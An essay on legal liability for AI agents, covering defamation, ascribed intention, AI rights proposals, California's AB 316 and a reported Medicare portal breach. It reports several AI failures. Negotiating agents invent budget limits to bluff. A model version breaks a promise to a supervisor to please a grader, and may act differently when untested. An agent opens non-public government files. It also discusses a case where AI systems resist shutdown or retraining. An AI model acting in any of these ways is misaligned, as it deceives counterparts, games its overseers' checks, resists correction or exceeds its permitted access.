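Vermont's new law contains some of these safeguards. It gives people a right to contest certain decisions based on profiling and requires impact assessments for some uses of profiling, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so people can't sue under it if the company doesn't resolve their complaint.

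The law professor Frank Pasquale thought that Balkin's three laws needed a fourth. He proposed it in a comment on Balkin's lecture, and the comment's subtitle calls for "Preserving Attribution, Responsibility, and Explainability". The fourth law was meant "to ensure the viability" of the other three, according to the abstract in barnoldlaw's *Turing and a Fourth Law of Robotics* (2017). Pasquale also wanted a wider range of methods for identifying algorithmic nuisance, and the trouble with counting wrongful rejections suggests that this is necessary.

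An applicant can't invoke Balkin's duties until she knows which company owes them. One firm may have supplied her data, another produced the score and a third set the cut-off, and each can blame the others. With a rule on attribution, she would at least know which companies were involved.

Pasquale restated the idea in his 2020 book, *New Laws of Robotics*, as the last of four laws of his own. Selinger and Pasquale (2021) list the four in *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity*. Robots and AI should complement professionals instead of replacing them, should not counterfeit humanity, and should not intensify zero-sum arms races. They must also always indicate who created, controls and owns them. This last law, at least as worded, is narrower than the 2017 proposal, because naming a company doesn't explain how its program reached a decision.

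Its wording also makes the machine responsible for identifying its owner, which seems an odd way to build on Balkin. In *Humanizing Automation* (2021), a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman explains that Pasquale holds only humans responsible for what machines do. Shneiderman admired the principles but wanted to know which government agencies would enforce them, and with what deadlines and penalties. Even strict enforcement would leave some cases unclear, because the people named on a robot may not be the ones at fault. According to a Brooklyn Law Notes article on the new laws, someone who hacks into a robot or disables its constraints is responsible for the harm it then does.

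## Who answers for AI agents that pursue goals

The law can readily hold a hacker responsible for using a robot to hurt someone, because the hacker intended the harm. Balkin observed in 2015 that the law has more trouble when a program causes harm that nobody intended. He returned to the problem with Ian Ayres, a colleague at Yale.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out that liability often depends on intention, and that AI agents, "at least the ones we currently have", lack human-like intentions. A firm might therefore escape liability by having a program do work that would make the firm liable if an employee did it. In American copyright law, for example, damages can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. Ayres and Balkin think a language model can't infringe wilfully, no matter how much it copies.

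### Liability without a guilty mind

They borrow two methods the law already uses on people and companies. One is ascribed intention, where the law treats an actor as having an intention whether or not the actor had it. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would do, whatever the actor had in mind. A driver who believed he was driving safely is still liable if a reasonable driver would have slowed down.

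When the law holds a person liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use a program. If the law already requires reasonable care or a higher standard, those people would owe the same duty. Nobody should get a lighter duty by using a program in place of a person. This rule would block much of the opportunism that Balkin had expected from owners.

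Sometimes the duty would become heavier. An American politician who sues a journalist for defamation has to prove actual malice, meaning that the journalist knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The same politician would only have to prove carelessness when suing the maker of a language model. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by arguing that the malice rule exists to stop people from censoring themselves for fear of a lawsuit, and that a program has no such fear.

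A company that expects lawsuits over careless statements about politicians may make its AI model refuse to discuss them, and its users then lose true information along with the false. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't usually protect speech more strongly for listeners' sake than for speakers'. That is a good answer to a constitutional objection, but users could still end up with a less useful model.

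### A false list of crimes

Suppose Ann asks a language model to list the crimes Ben has committed, and it lists crimes that never happened, with dates. Ayres and Balkin use an example like this to show what each party would owe.

They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because people expect journalists to check their sources, while a language model generates text by prediction. They see no sense in asking whether the model acted with malice. Its designer should choose training material with care, test the model, filter harmful output, keep fixing problems and warn users when the model is likely to be wrong. A warning wouldn't excuse a careless design. Often one company trains the basic model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, and each would owe Ben a duty that fits its part.

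Ann has intentions, so ordinary defamation law applies to her if she publishes the list. If Ben is a public figure and she wrote her prompt to get damaging material whether or not it was true, Ayres and Balkin would count that as actual malice. If she was only curious, she should still take reasonable steps to check the list before passing it on, because a reasonable user knows that models make things up. If another AI agent wrote the prompt, Ayres and Balkin would again treat the case as a question of product design.

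Ayres and Balkin expect that users will one day be able to rely on some models without checking their answers. Ben may then be worse off, because if the designer took reasonable care and Ann reasonably trusted the answer, neither was negligent and he gets nothing. They also want AI companies to bear the costs of the risks they impose on society, but a negligence rule doesn't fully do that, since a careful company pays nothing for the errors that remain. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, would come closer. Ayres and Balkin mention it as a possible standard but choose negligence for defamation.

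### Why an ascribed intention is not a homunculus

The presumption that a program intended something is a legal fiction used to make a human being or a company liable. It is like the fiction about a robot's guilty mind that Balkin raised in 2015. The presumption closely resembles the belief that Balkin calls a fallacy, but a judge who applies it makes no finding about what went on inside the program. Judges treat companies the same way, though a company has no single mind to examine.

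The fiction still carries some risk. Ayres and Balkin support it with a rule from the law of intentional injury, which treats a person who knows that a result is substantially certain as having wanted it. Their own presumption covers results that are merely foreseeable, so it reaches much further than that rule. Jurors may also misunderstand the fiction. If they hear that a program "intended" the harm, they might shift blame to the victim or the user, as many of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did. An objective standard is safer because it directs jurors' attention to what the people did.

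### Whether AI agents have intentions

Ayres and Balkin limit their claim about intentions to current systems, though their essay's title does not. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite the essay as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack minds, so responsibility must always lie with a human. They prefer to treat intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. The label is a little unfair, since Ayres and Balkin also propose using intent as a tool. Gervais and Nay, too, trace responsibility to humans, and they reject legal personhood for AI.

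They add evidence about behaviour. In one experiment, an AI agent had to build a small web service with a login system while the researchers' setup repeatedly caused failures, such as missing software or corrupted files. In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal. It rarely repeated a command that had failed, and usually tried another approach. It sometimes gave up, but then it described the obstacle instead of passing off an easier task as the one assigned. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because it then abandoned its plan and started afresh.

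In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, and the seller's agent had instructions to raise revenue and protect the seller's intellectual property. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints, though nobody had told them to bluff.

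These experiments are weak evidence of intention. Gervais and Nay don't name the model or report completion rates, and Claude Code, a coding tool, designed, ran and did the first evaluation of the experiments with little human steering. A chess program also never drifts from trying to win, so sticking to a goal doesn't establish intention. The model may also have learned to bluff from human writing about negotiation. But the results matter to liability even if we learn nothing about minds from them. Recklessness means going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk, and a company that knows its agents bluff will find it harder to call their next false statement an accident.

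Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, offer a better test, because they changed what a model had learned about its situation and checked whether its behaviour changed too. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often automated, scores what the model does and the training favours whatever scores well. A model may learn to do what its developers want or to get high scores from the grader. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, because the grader rewards what the developers want.

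To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a large set of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
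|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

So the later version depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. These were unfinished versions from a run without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. Within those limits, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a program has only the aims that somebody gave it, because nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that would put pleasing the grader ahead of honesty.

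This is goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that adjusts to keep producing some result. Human intention in criminal law involves more. A person who intends a fraud can usually understand that it is wrong, give reasons for it and suffer punishment. Højmark and colleagues did not test for any of this. A model can also break a promise to please a grader without wishing anyone well or ill. Ayres and Balkin have good grounds for writing that AI agents don't have intentions "in the way that humans do", but the unqualified phrase "without intentions" is harder to defend.

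The law has long dealt with animals, which have goals but no legal guilt. A dog chasing a postman changes course when he does, and a court can make its keeper pay for a bite without denying that the dog wanted to bite him. Gervais and Nay cite animals to argue that the law can allocate risk without settling what is in an animal's mind. They add that AI systems differ from animals because people design their objectives. Højmark and colleagues' results weaken that contrast, since training can produce an objective that nobody designed.

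Those results also make an objective standard harder to apply. A developer would normally show reasonable care by testing its model. But a model that has learned to produce what graders reward may do well on tests for that reason, then behave differently when it isn't being graded. Courts may have to ask whether the tests could have caught such a model, which is a much more technical question than whether the developer tested it at all.

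### Agents that obey the law themselves

If an agent has goals of its own, putting rules into the agent seems natural. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents and to require companies to design agents that refuse illegal orders. They acknowledge Asimov as a predecessor, but they would have agents follow ordinary law instead of a short list of rules fixed in advance. They argue that AI systems can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability, so future agents could look up the relevant law and even consult a lawyer in hard cases.

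This removes much of the technical obstacle that Delvaux relied on. Balkin's reason for regulating people still applies, because someone still decides what an agent must obey and whether to sell an agent that disobeys.

The best argument for the proposal concerns governments. American law often shields the state and its officials from lawsuits, so the threat of liability may do little to restrain them. Human employees sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and O'Keefe and colleagues fear that a government could replace them with "AI henchmen" that obey. This concern is close to Balkin's point about robot soldiers. Here, a rule that applies before the harm may be more useful than a right to sue afterwards.

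O'Keefe and colleagues offer their idea as a complement to liability for the people behind an agent. It makes much more sense in that role than as a replacement, because an agent that breaks its legal duty currently has nothing to pay damages with. Højmark and colleagues' findings also suggest that a company could train an agent to obey the law and end up with one that obeys only when it expects a grader to check. The company would then have to answer for any laws the agent breaks when it doesn't expect a check.

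### When nobody can be found

Ayres and Balkin assume that some human is responsible for every program. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan (2026) agrees that someone should be, but warns that this person may be impossible to find. In her abstract, published in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she distinguishes three situations: one firm builds and runs the agent, the builder and operator are different but known, or neither can be identified. She tests five kinds of liability, including negligence and strict liability, and finds that all fail when nobody can be identified.

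In her view, making the agent a legal person would not solve this. The law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to companies, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question and replace. An AI agent with no owner would have only "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation", so a victim could name it in a lawsuit but could not collect from it or make it stop.

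Rajagopalan would borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. Agents would need registration, identification and verification, someone able to pay for any harm, records covering their entire period of operation, and a way to suspend them. AI Frontiers reports similar proposals for agent IDs and registration, informed by a workshop in August 2026. These proposals would put Pasquale's demand for attribution into practice. Criminals won't register their agents, so registration would help most if banks and websites refused to deal with unregistered ones.

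### The case for AI rights

Some scholars think the law should give AI systems rights because they pursue goals. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider future systems that are at least as capable as humans and have goals humans don't want them to have. The company that owns such a system would have strong reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

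In an invented example, each side gets 5 if both keep the peace, 8 if it attacks alone, 0 if the other attacks alone, and 2 if both attack. Each side does better by attacking, whether its opponent is peaceful (8 instead of 5) or hostile (2 instead of 0), so both attack and get 2. If trade adds 10 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace, a side that expects peace gets 15 by keeping it and only 8 by attacking. A side that expects an attack should still attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

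Salib and Goldstein would therefore let these systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. They add that a system with property has something to lose, so the law could threaten it with fines. A system without rights that already expects its owner to switch it off has little reason to fear further penalties. Their proposal also partly answers Rajagopalan's point about assets.

Pointing out the homunculus fallacy does not answer Salib and Goldstein, because their argument applies to systems that plan and pursue goals, whether or not they are conscious. The argument does depend on humans having something worth buying and on the systems being unable to take by force what they would otherwise earn. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could keep some value even if machines were better at everything, because the machines' time would be too valuable to use on lesser tasks. They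 accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) contains a more modest version, in which personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can split up. A system might be a person only for making contracts, so that it could be sanctioned for breaking one. Gervais and Nay object that personhood could shift blame away from people who keep real control, and that an AI system can change form to avoid punishment. Their objection seems decisive for agents that a company owns and can switch off, because the company could otherwise put a risky business in the name of an agent with almost no money. Salib and Goldstein's case is more serious for systems that nobody can reliably control, the kind they have in mind.

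### What the law does now

California has moved towards Balkin's position. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The bill may have little practical effect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which the defence had succeeded. It gave *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt, relying on a popular account of the case that the decision doesn't quite support. Victims must still prove every part of their case. Business groups feared that the bill would keep out relevant evidence about an AI system, but the enacted text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability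 and other people's fault.

A defendant therefore can't argue that the AI did it, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned in *AB 316* (2025) that courts may struggle to decide what was foreseeable when systems behave unpredictably. Evidence like that from Gervais and Nay and from Højmark and colleagues could matter here, because a developer who knows that its agents find unexpected routes to a goal can foresee the general danger without foreseeing the route. The law also lets a defendant blame the victim, as the mock jurors did.

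A federal court in Florida reached a similar conclusion through product law in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let much of the case proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". MTSU's First Amendment site reports that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, though she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it.

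The ruling is only a modest precedent, because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and the case settled before any court decided whether they were. It suggests that a judge can examine a company's design choices without first deciding whether a chatbot has a mind. It gives less support to Ayres and Balkin's defamation example. They would treat a false list of crimes as the result of a defective product, but Ben's complaint would be about what the list said, and Conway's definition of a product excludes ideas and expressions.

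### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task. The public learned of the breach in September. Balkin's argument is one way to think about the case, though he did not make the comparison himself.

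The headlines treated the agent as the culprit. Offences of unauthorised access often require that somebody knew they had no permission. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agent to open those files, and the agent can't have a guilty mind, such a law may not apply to anyone, which is the gap Ayres and Balkin describe. Under an objective standard, a court would ask whether OpenAI had sensibly limited where the agent could go, watched what it did and kept the means to stop it. The Australians whose government held the files were not necessarily OpenAI's customers, so any duty OpenAI owed them would be the public duty that Balkin calls a duty not to be an algorithmic nuisance.

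The kind of agent O'Keefe and colleagues want would have stopped before the non-public files. That would have been better than any lawsuit, so their approach has a clear advantage here over relying on liability alone. But it could not have dealt with the delays that followed, because people decided when to tell the public what the agent had done in June. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. He took the complaint to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. Information Age (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, found emails and texts that showed delays in Canberra as well.
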